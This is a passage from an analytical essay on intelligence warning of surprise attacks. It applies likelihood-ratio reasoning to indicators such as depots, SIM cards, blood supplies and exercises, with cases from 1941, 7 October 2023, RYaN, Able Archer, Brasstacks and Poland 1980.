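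Outsiders still can't check the secret sources behind the American and British warnings. Most public information about them comes from officials of those two countries, who had good reason to describe a success in detail. The warnings were right about the invasion, but it is harder to know how much of the officials' confidence came from secret reports and how much from publicly available photographs.

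## Attackers who skip the expected preparations

Russia expected a short war, so it invaded Ukraine without mobilising first. Iraq could send tanks into Kuwait without full supplies because they would refuel at Kuwaiti fuel stations. The preparations an attacker needs depend on its plan, which may be careless, unusual or for a very short campaign. A missing preparation is therefore evidence against an attack only if the attacker would have needed it for its particular plan.

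### How the plan changes the evidence

Suppose an attacker might be planning either a long war or a quick raid. The chance that a preparation is absent before an attack is then an average over the two plans, in which the vertical bar means "given":

*P(absent | attack) = P(long war | attack) × P(absent | long war) + P(raid | attack) × P(absent | raid)*

In an example with invented figures, a government has massed troops at a border, and analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that it will attack and an 80 per cent chance that it is bluffing. Attackers who plan a long war fill their forward depots 95 per cent of the time, and raiders only 10 per cent. Bluffers fill them 60 per cent of the time, because they want to look serious. Satellite photographs then show that the depots are empty, as they would be for 40 per cent of bluffers.

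| What the analyst assumes about any attack | Chance of empty depots before an attack | Likelihood ratio | New probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be a long war | 5% | 0.13 | 3% |
| Either plan is equally likely | 47.5% | 1.2 | 23% |
| It would be a raid | 90% | 2.25 | 36% |

If an analyst assumes that any attack would begin a long war, empty depots almost rule one out. They should worry an analyst who assumes a raid, because raiders need full depots less than bluffers do. For an analyst who is unsure of the plan, empty depots barely change the chance of an attack, but they raise the chance that an attack, if it comes, will be a raid from 50 to about 95 per cent.

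### The sheepskin story of 1941

A popular story about Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 seems to be a clear example of this mistake. Its main source is *The Chief Culprit* (2008) by Viktor Suvorov, the pen name of a former officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence.

In his account, the head of the GRU, General Filipp Golikov, did not trust documents and looked for physical signs. He calculated that an army invading Russia would need at least six million sheepskin coats. Slaughtering enough sheep would make mutton cheaper, so his agents infiltrated organisations connected with sheep farming, and he received mutton prices twice a day. German gun oil also congealed in severe frost, so agents collected cloths that German soldiers had used to clean their weapons and smuggled them across the border wrapped around iron tools. They also sent lamps and lighters for the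 German fuel inside.

Soviet experts found no winter oil or winter fuel, and no German division had the 15,000 coats that Golikov expected. He told Stalin that Germany had not begun to prepare for war with the Soviet Union and had only massed its troops.

Suvorov says he heard the explanation in a lecture at the GRU's academy, long after the war. He says he later found confirmation while working at the agency's headquarters, but he doesn't say what it was and cites no document. The story also supports his book's argument that Stalin was about to attack Germany. It explains how Stalin could have been surprised without being foolish, and why he kept promoting Golikov. In *Doktryna wojenna Związku Radzieckiego lat 30. w Lodołamaczu Wiktora Suworowa*, Polak (2026) compares an earlier Suvorov book with the work of historians and calls his theses controversial, though several historians support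 them in part.

Surviving documents show the GRU doing much more ordinary intelligence work. Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups* quotes a letter of 3 June 1941 in which the GRU asked the Soviet security service to help locate German army headquarters in Königsberg, Warsaw, Lublin and elsewhere. A list of archive documents from Russia's Presidential Library includes a January telegram to the GRU from Berlin about German military preparations. These records don't rule out that the GRU also watched sheep, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that it had decided to ignore troop movements until sheepskin coats appeared.

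Moscow's disbelief has another explanation. According to the CIA's *What Stalin Knew*, a review of a book by David Murphy, warnings of the German buildup poured in from all over Europe and even Japan. Soviet leaders used them, if at all, to avoid anything Germany might see as a provocation.

The German half of the story is better supported. The blog Strange History (2016) notes that the German army's quartermaster general warned in late November 1941 that the army was not ready for a Russian winter, and that the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, appealed to the public on the radio in December. The blog disputes the usual explanations for the shortage, so the expectation of a three-month campaign may not fully explain it.

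Even if Golikov did watch for coats, they were a doubtful indicator. Germany attacked in June, months before the severe frost, and it controlled meat prices during the war, so a glut of mutton might not have shown in them. Suvorov defends the reasoning by quoting German generals who also thought it impossible to defeat so large a country in a few months, but Hitler made the decision, and he believed it was possible. The story illustrates the error well but is poor evidence that the error caused the surprise of 1941.

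### Hamas and the Israeli SIM cards

Israel's failure to foresee the attack of 7 October 2023 is much better documented. That morning Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, sent thousands of fighters into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Hamas did not need armoured divisions, bridges or a long supply line because its targets were a short drive from its bases.

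Israeli officers had planned for a much smaller attack. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* summarises the army inquiries published in February 2025. Southern Command, the regional headquarters, had assumed that at worst about 70 attackers would cross at two places, but about 5,000 came. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, also found that Israel had expected any major attack to come from several fronts at once, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). On that assumption, a quiet border with Lebanon would have seemed reassuring.

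Israel had a description of Hamas's real plan, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall". Shin Bet says Israel obtained one version in 2018 and another in 2022. Hamas also practised the plan, and a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that the training showed it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024).

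Because Hamas held large exercises for months, the training was weak evidence of when an attack would come, but much better evidence of what kind of attack to prepare for.

On the evening of 6 October, Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of SIM cards, some for Israeli mobile networks, had become active in Gaza. Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* says Hamas had probably used a string of emojis to tell its elite force to equip itself with the Israeli cards. Officials discussed the matter until 11:30 p.m. and noted that such activity occurred every few weeks. It had happened at Passover in 2022, for instance, and *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024) reports that Shin Bet and the army had attributed such episodes to a drill.

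Accounts differ on how unusual the activation was. Shin Bet said that 45 SIM cards came on gradually from the evening of 5 October, and that a similar number had come on at the same time a year earlier. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) says that far more cards came on than before, and across a wider area. Shin Bet's count is more precise, but the agency was explaining its own mistake.

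The comparison with 2022 may also be less reassuring than it looked. According to Zitun, Hamas originally planned to attack during the Jewish High Holidays that autumn but postponed. If the SIM cards activated in autumn 2022 were part of that plan, Shin Bet was treating preparations for a postponed attack as a harmless drill.

Even if the earlier activations are taken at face value, activation of the cards was still some evidence of a coming attack. If the cards were activated on one ordinary night in 21, and Hamas was certain to activate them before an attack, then activation was 21 times as likely on the night before an attack as on an ordinary night. An analyst who had put the chance of a large attack the next morning at 1 in 1,000 should have raised it to about 2 per cent. Southern Command could reasonably have thought an attack unlikely on this evidence alone, but 2 per cent is high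 enough to justify putting more soldiers on alert.

*October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports details that Israel's military censors cleared for publication in November 2026. Besides the cards, Israeli intelligence noticed unusual movements by rocket units, changes in the positions of anti-tank units, suspicious activity by senior Hamas officials, and movement near a bunker belonging to the group's military chief, Mohammed Deif. It also detected Deif entering a tunnel that Hamas had prepared as an emergency shelter.

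Officials explained each sign separately. They took the cards as a sign of a drill and attributed other movements to fear of assassination, because the press had reported that the cabinet had discussed killing Hamas leaders. But leaders hiding from an Israeli strike had no use for phones that work in Israel, and the commander would not usually enter an emergency shelter for an ordinary drill. An attack would explain all five signs, including the move to the shelter, since Israel was bound to retaliate.

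This is easier to see now than it was at 3 a.m. Many of the officers knew only some of the signs, partly because the army was protecting its sources. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* quotes the military inquiry's view that an alert would probably have followed if one authority had known all of them.

### What seemed reassuring that night

Hamas had organised violent riots at the border on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday 6 October was unusually quiet. A duty intelligence officer told investigators he had nothing to write in his daily report. The quiet encouraged complacency, although a group planning a surprise attack has good reason to stop provoking the guards. To use invented figures, if riots took place on 80 per cent of ordinary Fridays but on only 20 per cent of Fridays just before an attack, quiet would be four times as likely on a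 Friday just before an attack as on an ordinary one.

Israel missed other signs because hardly anyone was looking for them. At 3:30 a.m. Shin Bet thought Hamas's forces were still in peacetime positions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Timeline probes October 6, hours leading up to October 7 massacre*, but some squad commanders were already hiding near the border. Unit 8200 had long since stopped monitoring lower-ranking fighters, and the one drone that routinely flew over Gaza had its camera off until 4 a.m.

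Misunderstanding the plan also affected the response. At midnight the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, and his intelligence chief considered three explanations for the SIM cards: a fairly minor attack, a drill, or an attempt by at most dozens of fighters to cross at a few points. Shin Bet later sent a team of about a dozen to the border, which might have helped against a small infiltration. But Hamas breached the border at 117 points, starting at 6:29 a.m., and killed many of the team's members.

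Zitun reports that in July 2022 Finkelman, then a senior staff officer, concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised an attack as a drill, or if Israel mistook its readiness for fear. He also ordered preparations against "Jericho Wall", but nothing came of them. On the night itself, he reportedly made both mistakes, taking Hamas's preparations for a drill and its readiness for fear.

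The inquiries reached different conclusions about how much warning Israel had. One of the army's own inquiries found in February 2025 that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance. But a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, that had reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries found in November 2025 that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The panel's conclusion fits the evidence better, given the plan, the training and the warnings from junior staff.

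i24NEWS's *IDF review panel* adds that some of the inquiries were inadequate and that none had examined how the army handled "Jericho Wall". Roni Numa, the general now investigating this, said in July 2026 that Israel had failed to understand plans left "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Israel still had no state commission of inquiry in October 2026, as Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports, so most of the public evidence comes from agencies that investigated themselves.

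### Strikes, small islands and raids

Several other kinds of attack require little stockpiling of blood, bridging equipment or fuel on the ground. Aircraft can strike from their normal bases and return the same day. In June 1981 Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad with eight bombers and six escorting fighters. An observer looking for field hospitals or supply columns beforehand would have found none.

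A few hundred marines may be enough to seize a small island with a weak garrison. They might need a few dozen units of blood, which one large hospital could supply without anyone noticing. A warship can carry their food, fuel and surgeons, and supplies for holding the island can follow after the landing.

| Plan | What the attacker can do without | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Air or missile strike | Troops at the border, bridges, field hospitals | Recent target data, loaded weapons, often tanker aircraft, protection against retaliation |
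| Seizure of a small island | Reservists, large forward dumps | Ships or helicopters, a landing force, knowledge of the beaches and the garrison |
| Raid across a land border | Almost all supply and repair units | Scouting, a way through the defences, fighters who know their targets |
| Invasion against expected weak resistance | Mobilisation, weeks of supplies | Enough troops for the first days, routes, people to run the captured territory |

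Most of these needs are also common in peacetime. Air forces load weapons for practice, and navies carry marines on routine voyages. An attacker can meet most of these needs within a day or two. Analysts should therefore expect less warning of a strike or raid than of a large invasion, and should be much less reassured when they see no buildup.

### A separate list for each plan

Defenders of indicator lists can reply that every attack still requires some preparation. Hamas did without supply columns, but it had to give its fighters phones, hide its leaders and tell people about the plan. The Israeli inquiry found that dozens of operatives knew of the plan at first, hundreds by Friday evening and thousands of Gazans overnight. One captured fighter said he had time to say goodbye to his family by phone.

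The reply is correct, but an attacker's remaining needs help the defender only if somebody can observe them in time and recognise them. The historian Azar Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, claims that surprise succeeded every time an attacker attempted it in the 20th century. The record probably overstates how often surprise succeeds, because a government that cancels an attack after losing surprise may leave no trace of having planned one. But his claim is a useful warning against assuming that evidence of a remaining need will reach the right person.

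Analysts can improve their chances by writing a separate indicator list for each plausible plan. For each one, they can work through these steps:

1. Write down what the attacker would be trying to achieve, how long it would expect to fight and how much resistance it would expect. These should be the opponent's beliefs, even if the analysts think them foolish.
2. List what the plan requires before the first shot, and how late the attacker could leave each item.
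3. Estimate how often each item occurs in peacetime, and how likely the analysts are to see it.
4. Give each plan a provisional weight, and keep some for plans that nobody has thought of.
5. Judge each new observation, including each absence, under every plan before combining the results.

Captured plans, exercises and leaders' private remarks can suggest what belongs on the first list. Past attacks are a less reliable guide. Hanauer and Connell criticise Israeli intelligence for concentrating on tactics Hamas had already used.

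With several lists, however, an analyst can explain away any reassuring evidence. They can take missing hospitals as a sign of a raid, and missing landing craft as a sign of a helicopter assault. To avoid this, analysts should decide which plans to consider, how likely each one is, and some steps they would expect to see under each, all before the evidence arrives. If they look properly for those steps and find none, they should lower that plan's probability too.

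For Gaza, a list based on "Jericho Wall" could have included Israeli SIM cards, rocket units preparing to fire, fighters moving to the fence and leaders going underground. Israel had the plan for years before the attack and could have written such a list in advance, although it is easier to write in hindsight. Israeli officers found a separate explanation for each sign, and those explanations would have been harder to accept if the signs had already been listed together.

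## Preparations that no attack followed

The Israeli SIM cards that were activated in Gaza in the autumn of 2022 may have been part of preparations for an attack that Hamas postponed, although the activation looked like part of a drill. There are four main reasons why no attack follows an alarm, and how far analysts should trust an indicator afterwards depends on the reason.

| Why no attack followed | What the indicator had detected | What analysts should do with it |
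|---|---|---|
| Analysts misread an ordinary event | Nothing to do with an attack | Lower its likelihood ratio or drop it |
| The state was preparing to defend itself | A real fear of war | Use it to rule out a drill, but not to identify the attacker |
| The state prepared an attack and called it off | A real plan | Keep it, and estimate the final decision separately |
| The state postponed its attack | A real plan with a later date | Keep it, and go on watching |

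Suppose an indicator has appeared 20 times, and an attack followed within a month in 4 of those cases. Its success rate appears to be 20 per cent. If an attack came later in 3 of the other cases, the rate is 35 per cent. If the government planned an attack in another 3 cases but abandoned it, the indicator detected a planned attack in 50 per cent of cases.

### Operation RYaN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security and intelligence service (the KGB), told his officers that their main objective was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The project to detect such preparations became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

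In February 1983 KGB headquarters in Moscow sent its London station a directive with twenty tasks. Officers were to find out, among other things, where British leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Oleg Gordievsky, one of these officers, was secretly working for Britain and later published the directive. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, thinks many of these signs would have been very poor indicators of a nuclear attack, but makes an exception for a few, especially activity at missile depots.

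According to the Nuclear Museum, the London officers also had to watch the price of blood at donor centres and the number of lights on in buildings at night. British donors gave blood free, so the price could not have risen before an attack.

Ministry lights stay on late for many reasons, including budgets, elections and crises elsewhere. Suppose officials were certain to work late before a nuclear attack, but also did so on one ordinary night in four. Lit windows would then have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the chance of an attack the next day was one in 100,000, seeing lit windows would raise it to about four in 100,000.

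The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is a fuller list. It includes full car parks near the White House, officials leaving dinners early, former presidents arriving in Washington, museums closing for repairs and the mass slaughter of livestock. It also includes much better indicators, such as the loading of nuclear bombs onto aircraft that are not part of the alert force. An air force has little reason to do this unless it is preparing for war.

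The finished list had 292 indicators, and that number was itself a problem. If each appeared by chance in 5 per cent of two-week periods, officers would see about 15 of them every fortnight even in complete peace. Someone would then have to decide how much weight to give each one, and the Soviet bloc's intelligence services were still arguing about this in the autumn of 1983.

The 1984 list also includes mass campaigns for blood donors, with more paid donors and appeals on television. These are much weaker evidence than stocks of blood near a border. Hospitals need donors all year, so at least one of the sixteen NATO countries was probably running a campaign in most months. A country planning a surprise attack would also have had good reason not to appeal for blood on television. According to the 1983 directive, the West would prepare "with the utmost secrecy".

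The KGB was still reporting blood donation campaigns in 1988. Its monthly report for February, *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1988), mentions growing blood supplies in Britain and France and a "Day of the Blood Donor" in Turkey, for which members of parliament gave blood. The same report discusses missiles that the two sides had agreed to eliminate.

Gordievsky recalled that KGB stations felt obliged to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Such reports were about as likely whether or not an attack was being prepared (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so collecting more of them could not help Moscow tell which was true.

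According to Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, the senior KGB officer Lev Shapkin told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf in August 1984 that the indicators needed revision and that "not getting deceived" was a problem. Wolf called the whole effort a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs. The KGB nevertheless received funding for 300 new posts to run the system.

### Did the Soviet Union mistake Able Archer for an attack?

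In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres that involved 300,000 people by the Soviet count. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November he saw an urgent telegram from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases, and that the KGB feared the countdown to a nuclear strike had begun.

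Some evidence supports him. Eight days after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. A confidential military journal, where there was less reason to write propaganda, repeated the point in February 1984. Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that some nuclear units had gone on combat alert. In a 1990 report, a board advising the American president on intelligence concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

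The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. In archives from several former Soviet allies, he found that East German and Czechoslovak officers knew the exercise's purpose and much of its script. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers were also listening to the circuits NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order. The Soviet bloc's alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise began simulating the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders would hardly have relaxed then if they had feared that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike.

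Miles also argues that RYaN could not have caused a panic, because it was still a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. This goes a little too far, since Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf in October 1983 that some officers abroad were already reporting on the indicators every two weeks. But Kryuchkov also said that the central decisions about the system had yet to be made. Miles found no document linking RYaN to Able Archer, and the claim that they were linked depends on Gordievsky's memory.

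Both sides can cite Yesin, who said that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise but could not rule out a strike. His account is probably the best short description of the Soviet military's view. There is good evidence that the Soviets took unusual precautions, but only weak evidence that their leaders came close to striking first. Some doubt is reasonable because the KGB's archives remain mostly closed. The American record is also incomplete. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reports that the State Department had quietly deleted records of the episode from one of its official histories.

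If Miles is right, Soviet commanders stayed fairly calm because they had better evidence than lights and blood donations. They were listening for the release order that an attack would have required.

### The Brasstacks crisis

In the winter of 1986–87 India held Brasstacks, one of the largest exercises in its history, in the desert of Rajasthan. Common estimates range from about 250,000 to 400,000 troops. The troops carried live ammunition and faced a part of Pakistan where the main north-south road and railway run fairly close to the border, so an attack there could have cut the country in two.

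Pakistan asked for details and thought India's answers incomplete. When its own exercises ended, it kept the troops in the field. In January 1987 it moved its two armoured reserves to positions opposite the Indian state of Punjab, where the Indian government was fighting a Sikh insurgency. India now feared an attack and rushed troops to the Punjab border. The two governments opened talks at the end of January and agreed on 4 February to start withdrawing forces, one sector at a time.

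Both countries seemed to be preparing an attack by Grabo's test, which is whether the forces near a border exceed what its defence requires. India had far more armour in Rajasthan than it needed to defend the desert there. Pakistan's reserves had moved hurriedly and could have driven into Indian Punjab.

The test failed partly because a very large exercise can also bring in more troops than a defence requires. Pakistan is narrow and has little room to retreat, so it had a defensive reason to place its tanks where they could threaten Indian territory. The test was still useful for establishing that each army could attack, so both governments were right to worry.

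Pakistan's moves came after India's, so a chronology would have helped India more than a count of tanks. Suppose, with invented figures, that Pakistan would move its reserves in this way before 80 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of ordinary winters. The likelihood ratio is then 16. But if Pakistan would also move them in 60 per cent of winters when a huge Indian army was exercising across the border, the ratio for such a winter is only about 1.3. A warning office that records the enemy's movements but not its own side's can therefore mistake a reaction to those movements by its own side for preparation to attack.

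Brasstacks may have been more than an exercise. P. N. Hoon, who commanded India's western army at the time, later claimed that it was meant to bring about a war with Pakistan. Most accounts describe it as an ambitious drill, perhaps partly intended to intimidate. If Hoon was right, Pakistan was right to be alarmed, and its response may have helped prevent an attack.

### Poland in December 1980

In the summer of 1980, strikes in Poland led to the creation of Solidarity, a trade union independent of the Communist government. Soviet leaders feared that the Polish government would lose control. A Soviet document published after the Cold War shows that in late August a group of these leaders proposed bringing four divisions to full readiness and calling up as many as 25,000 reservists.

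Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish general staff who was spying for the CIA, reported in early December that a much larger force was to be ready to enter Poland by 8 December under cover of an exercise. It would consist of fifteen Soviet divisions, two Czechoslovak and one East German. He added that officers in civilian clothes were already scouting the routes. Such scouting, like Iraq's secret scouting of Kuwait in 1990, would have been an odd thing to do merely for show.

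On 2 December Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, warned President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union was readying its forces to intervene, but said nobody knew whether it had decided to do so. Carter warned Moscow privately and publicly. On 5 December Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow. The Polish party leader, Stanisław Kania, argued there that an invasion would provoke a national uprising and promised to restore order himself, and the troops did not go in.

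Turner's warning was good, although no invasion followed, because he distinguished the preparations, for which he had strong evidence, from the decision to invade, for which he had little. An analyst who recorded it as a simple false alarm would wrongly conclude that scouting parties and mobilising reservists are poor indicators.

Historians still disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to invading. Carter's warnings may have deterred an invasion, or Kania may have talked Brezhnev out of one. Soviet leaders may also have planned to send troops in only if the Polish government agreed, or have used the preparations mainly to frighten the Poles into acting. Cloud hid much of the region from American satellites at the time, and later evidence suggested that fewer divisions were ready than the plan required. The episode may therefore have been partly a coercive buildup and not only a cancelled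 attack.

The following spring another Warsaw Pact exercise, Soyuz-81, ran almost two weeks past its planned end, and again no invasion came. Pakistan's extended exercises in 1986 did not lead to war either. In contrast, Allied Resolve, an exercise in Belarus, ran past its end date just before Russia invaded Ukraine. A government can prolong an exercise to prepare an attack, but it can also do so to keep up pressure or because it is afraid to send its troops home.

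Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, studied the agency's performance in *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis* (2000). His main criticism concerns 13 December 1981, when the Polish government imposed martial law with its own army and police. Washington had given no warning, although Kukliński had supplied the plans. Analysts had concentrated on a Soviet invasion and thought the Poles unlikely to impose martial law themselves. The indicators of an invasion had detected a real danger in 1980, but they also drew attention away from a Polish crackdown, the less demanding option that Moscow preferred.

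### Attacks that came late

Of the 162 planned attacks in Whaley's study, 71 started late, most often because of bad weather or administrative problems. According to Grabo, the German offensive at Verdun in February 1916 was postponed nine times because of the weather. An analyst who knew every original date and recorded a false alarm whenever one passed without an attack would have been wrong 71 times, each time shortly before the attack began.

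These figures give a rough idea of how reassuring it should be when a predicted attack date passes quietly. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent and has a reliable report of the planned date. If 56 per cent of attacks start on time or early, the date will pass quietly in 44 per cent of cases where an attack is coming and in all cases where none is. After a quiet day, the analyst should therefore lower the estimate to about 31 per cent. Further quiet weeks should lower it more, unless the troops are still in place and supplies are still arriving.

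The Dutch were warned time after time of a German attack that was then postponed. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, opposed Hitler and told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date set for the attack in the west. The first was 12 November 1939. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times, often at the last minute, before it came on 10 May 1940.

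Such warnings would have been wrong about 29 times out of 30 as predictions of a particular day, but for six months they were right that Germany intended to attack soon. Oster gave a week's notice of the final date, but the Dutch ignored it. Grabo writes that they did not alert their forces, though the army had been mobilised since the previous August. The Belgians ordered a general alert. French intelligence warned its government on 9 May that the attack would come the next day, apparently without effect.

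Like the monthly reports before the Korean War, Oster's warnings named one date after another. But Oster also reported the postponements, so the Dutch could explain why no attack had come without assuming that he was inventing the plans. They could also see that Germany was already at war with France and Britain. Whaley found that the more false alerts came before an attack, the more likely the attack was to achieve surprise. He noted that several superb sources, including Oster, lost credibility because the enemy unexpectedly postponed operations they had reported correctly.

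Staying on alert for six months is expensive, and tired troops become careless. A government can limit both problems by taking lasting precautions, such as preparing bridges for demolition, and saving full alerts for the most dangerous days. It can also ask analysts to estimate the chance of an attack over the next three months instead of on a given morning. American intelligence expected North Vietnam's 1972 offensive from about mid-February, and the offensive began on 30 March. Grabo considers those forecasts essentially right, and argues that it could have been dangerous to tell commanders in February that they had another six weeks.

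### The buildups that nobody studies

After a surprise attack, governments hold inquiries and historians search the archives for missed warning signs, but hardly anyone writes a book about a buildup that ended without an attack. The published record therefore overrepresents attacks, which makes indicators seem more reliable than they are.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an indicator appeared before 8 of 10 attacks and in 30 of 200 buildups that ended peacefully. If historians have studied all the attacks but only 2 of those 30 peaceful buildups, the published record will show an attack following 8 of the indicator's 10 appearances, or 80 per cent. The true figure is 8 of 38, or about 21 per cent.

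Grabo calls the examples in her article on timing "truly representative". They may well represent how hard it is to predict a date, but because an attack or intervention followed in every one, they cannot show how often similar preparations led to neither.

Later events also affect which buildups people study. The Russian deployment near Ukraine in spring 2021 looked like a false alarm until the invasion, and then like a first stage. If Russia had never invaded, few people would now examine what its troops left behind that April. The false alarms that become famous, such as Able Archer in 1983, are usually the most frightening ones. Soviet-bloc officers watched the 1981 Able Archer exercise calmly, and it attracted far less attention.

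Another bias makes indicators look less reliable than they are. A warning that leads to reinforcements may prevent the attack, and the warning then counts as a false alarm. This may have happened when Iraq threatened Kuwait in October 1994. Nobody can tell how often it happens without access to the other side's records.

Analysts could reduce these biases by keeping a register of every appearance of an indicator, including those during routine exercises. They would have to make each entry before they knew the outcome, note the period in which they expected an attack, and later return to the entry to decide why none had come. The KGB unintentionally kept something close to such a register in its monthly RYaN reports. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes summaries of these reports that run to April 1989. No nuclear attack came in any of those months, so analysts could use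 the reports to estimate how often some of the 292 indicators appeared in peacetime, though officers who felt obliged to report alarms probably inflated the count.

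## How attackers hide, disguise or fake the indicators

Analysts can use a register of past exercises and attacks to judge how much weight to give an indicator. But an opponent who learns which indicators they watch can change how often those indicators appear by hiding, disguising or faking them.

| Method | Example with blood supplies | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| *Suppression*: leaving a preparation out, making it late or making it unseen | Flying the blood in at night, hours before the attack | Troops who are less ready |
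| *Disguise*: making the preparation openly under an innocent label | Delivering the blood for an announced exercise | Running exercises realistic enough to be believed |
| *Faking*: showing a preparation without meaning to attack, or staging its reversal | Sending blood forward as a bluff, or sending some back for show before an attack | Wasted supplies, or forces briefly out of place |

### Suppression

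In the earlier invented example, the army moves blood forward before 80 per cent of its attacks and in 4 per cent of its other exercises, and a sighting raises the probability of an attack from 2 to 29 per cent. Suppose the army learns to hide three quarters of the deliveries it makes before attacks, so that analysts see blood before only 20 per cent of them. A sighting now raises the probability to only about 9 per cent, and seeing no blood lowers it to only about 1.7 per cent. Analysts who don't know about the hiding will still calculate 0.4 per cent when they see no blood, and will greatly underestimate the risk.

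An army can avoid a conspicuous rush of supply trains before an attack by filling depots near the border years ahead. Observers may well see the earlier trains, but when war seems remote. The army then has to guard and maintain the depots, can't easily use the stocks elsewhere, and may lose them if the enemy strikes first. The method suits shells and bridging equipment, but not perishable supplies such as red blood cells.

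Commanders can also keep an attack secret by telling their troops about it late. Suppose each soldier who knows about an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of revealing it to someone who reports it. If 10,000 soldiers know for ten days, the enemy can expect about ten leaks. If they know for one day, it can expect about one. But the soldiers then have nine fewer days to study the route, rehearse and pack the right equipment. Russian units lost preparation time this way before invading Ukraine in 2022.

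Some attackers keep the secret even from senior officers. According to Grabo, the Japanese Navy's war plan of 5 November 1941 accurately described the coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia but omitted Pearl Harbor. Commanders passed on that part only by word of mouth, so an American spy who stole the plan would have had a genuine document that drew attention away from Hawaii.

### Disguise and realistic exercises

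The easiest disguise is a false label, such as the "rear services exercise" that covered the Soviet mobilisation in 1968. Egypt used several in the autumn of 1973. According to the Egyptian newspaper Watani, the army went on its highest alert under the pretext of a training exercise. On 2 October warships sailed south to block the approach to Israel through the Bab al-Mandeb strait, at the mouth of the Red Sea. Egypt said they were going to Southeast Asia for maintenance.

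Calling a deployment an exercise doesn't change what ordinary exercises look like, so analysts can still check whether it includes things that exercises normally lack. An army can reduce that difference by making its ordinary exercises more realistic. For example, if it starts bringing blood supplies and live ammunition to many of them, the share with blood supplies near the front might rise from 4 to 40 per cent. The likelihood ratio for blood supplies would then fall from 20 to 2, and seeing them would raise the probability of an attack to about 4 per cent instead of 29.

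Making blood deliveries a routine part of exercises takes time. If 1 of the army's last 25 exercises included blood, it must hold 15 more, all with blood, to raise the share to 40 per cent (16 of 40). At two large exercises a year, that would take more than seven years. The army does benefit somewhat from the extra deliveries, because they improve its medical staff's training.

Analysts can't assume that realistic exercises are a trick, because many armies want realistic training for its own sake. The ratio falls whatever the motive, and analysts who keep using the old one will raise an alarm at every exercise, so their readers will soon stop paying attention. Analysts also have to decide how far back to count. Blood appeared in all of the last 15 exercises, so if those are the best guide to the next one, the ratio is 80 to 100 and a delivery of blood is no longer a warning. The analysts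 would then need a finer indicator, such as the quantity of blood or the arrival of platelets.

### Faked preparations and faked reversals

A government can make real preparations for an attack it does not intend to carry out. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) describes how Hitler kept up the appearance of a coming invasion of Britain for more than a year after he cancelled it. The deception was flimsy, but the British believed it. In October 1952 the United States staged a false landing at Kojo, in Korea. According to Grabo, only the most senior commanders knew it was a bluff. The officers in charge of the naval bombardment and the carrier aircraft thought the landing was real and acted accordingly, which made the bluff convincing but used up fuel and shells.

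An attacker that wants surprise does better to pretend that its forces are standing down. On 4 October 1973, two days before Egypt attacked Israel, Egyptian media reported that the army had demobilised 20,000 reservists. According to the website yom-kippur-1973.info, Egypt also told military cadets to resume their courses on 9 October and allowed officers to go on pilgrimage to Mecca. The site adds that on the morning of the attack, special squads walked along the Suez Canal without helmets or weapons, swam, fished and ate oranges.

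The press report of a release took Egypt almost no effort. Even a real release would have weakened the attack little if the first assault didn't need those men. The number of reservists still in uniform was more useful to know. For example, using invented figures, if Egypt had called up 100,000 reservists and sent 20,000 home, it would still have had 80,000 more soldiers than usual.

All four signs also came from one plan, so together they deserve little more weight than one. A government that stages one such scene will probably stage the others. An analyst who thought each sign half as likely before an attack as during an exercise might multiply the ratios as if the signs were independent, and wrongly lower the probability of war from 50 to about 6 per cent.

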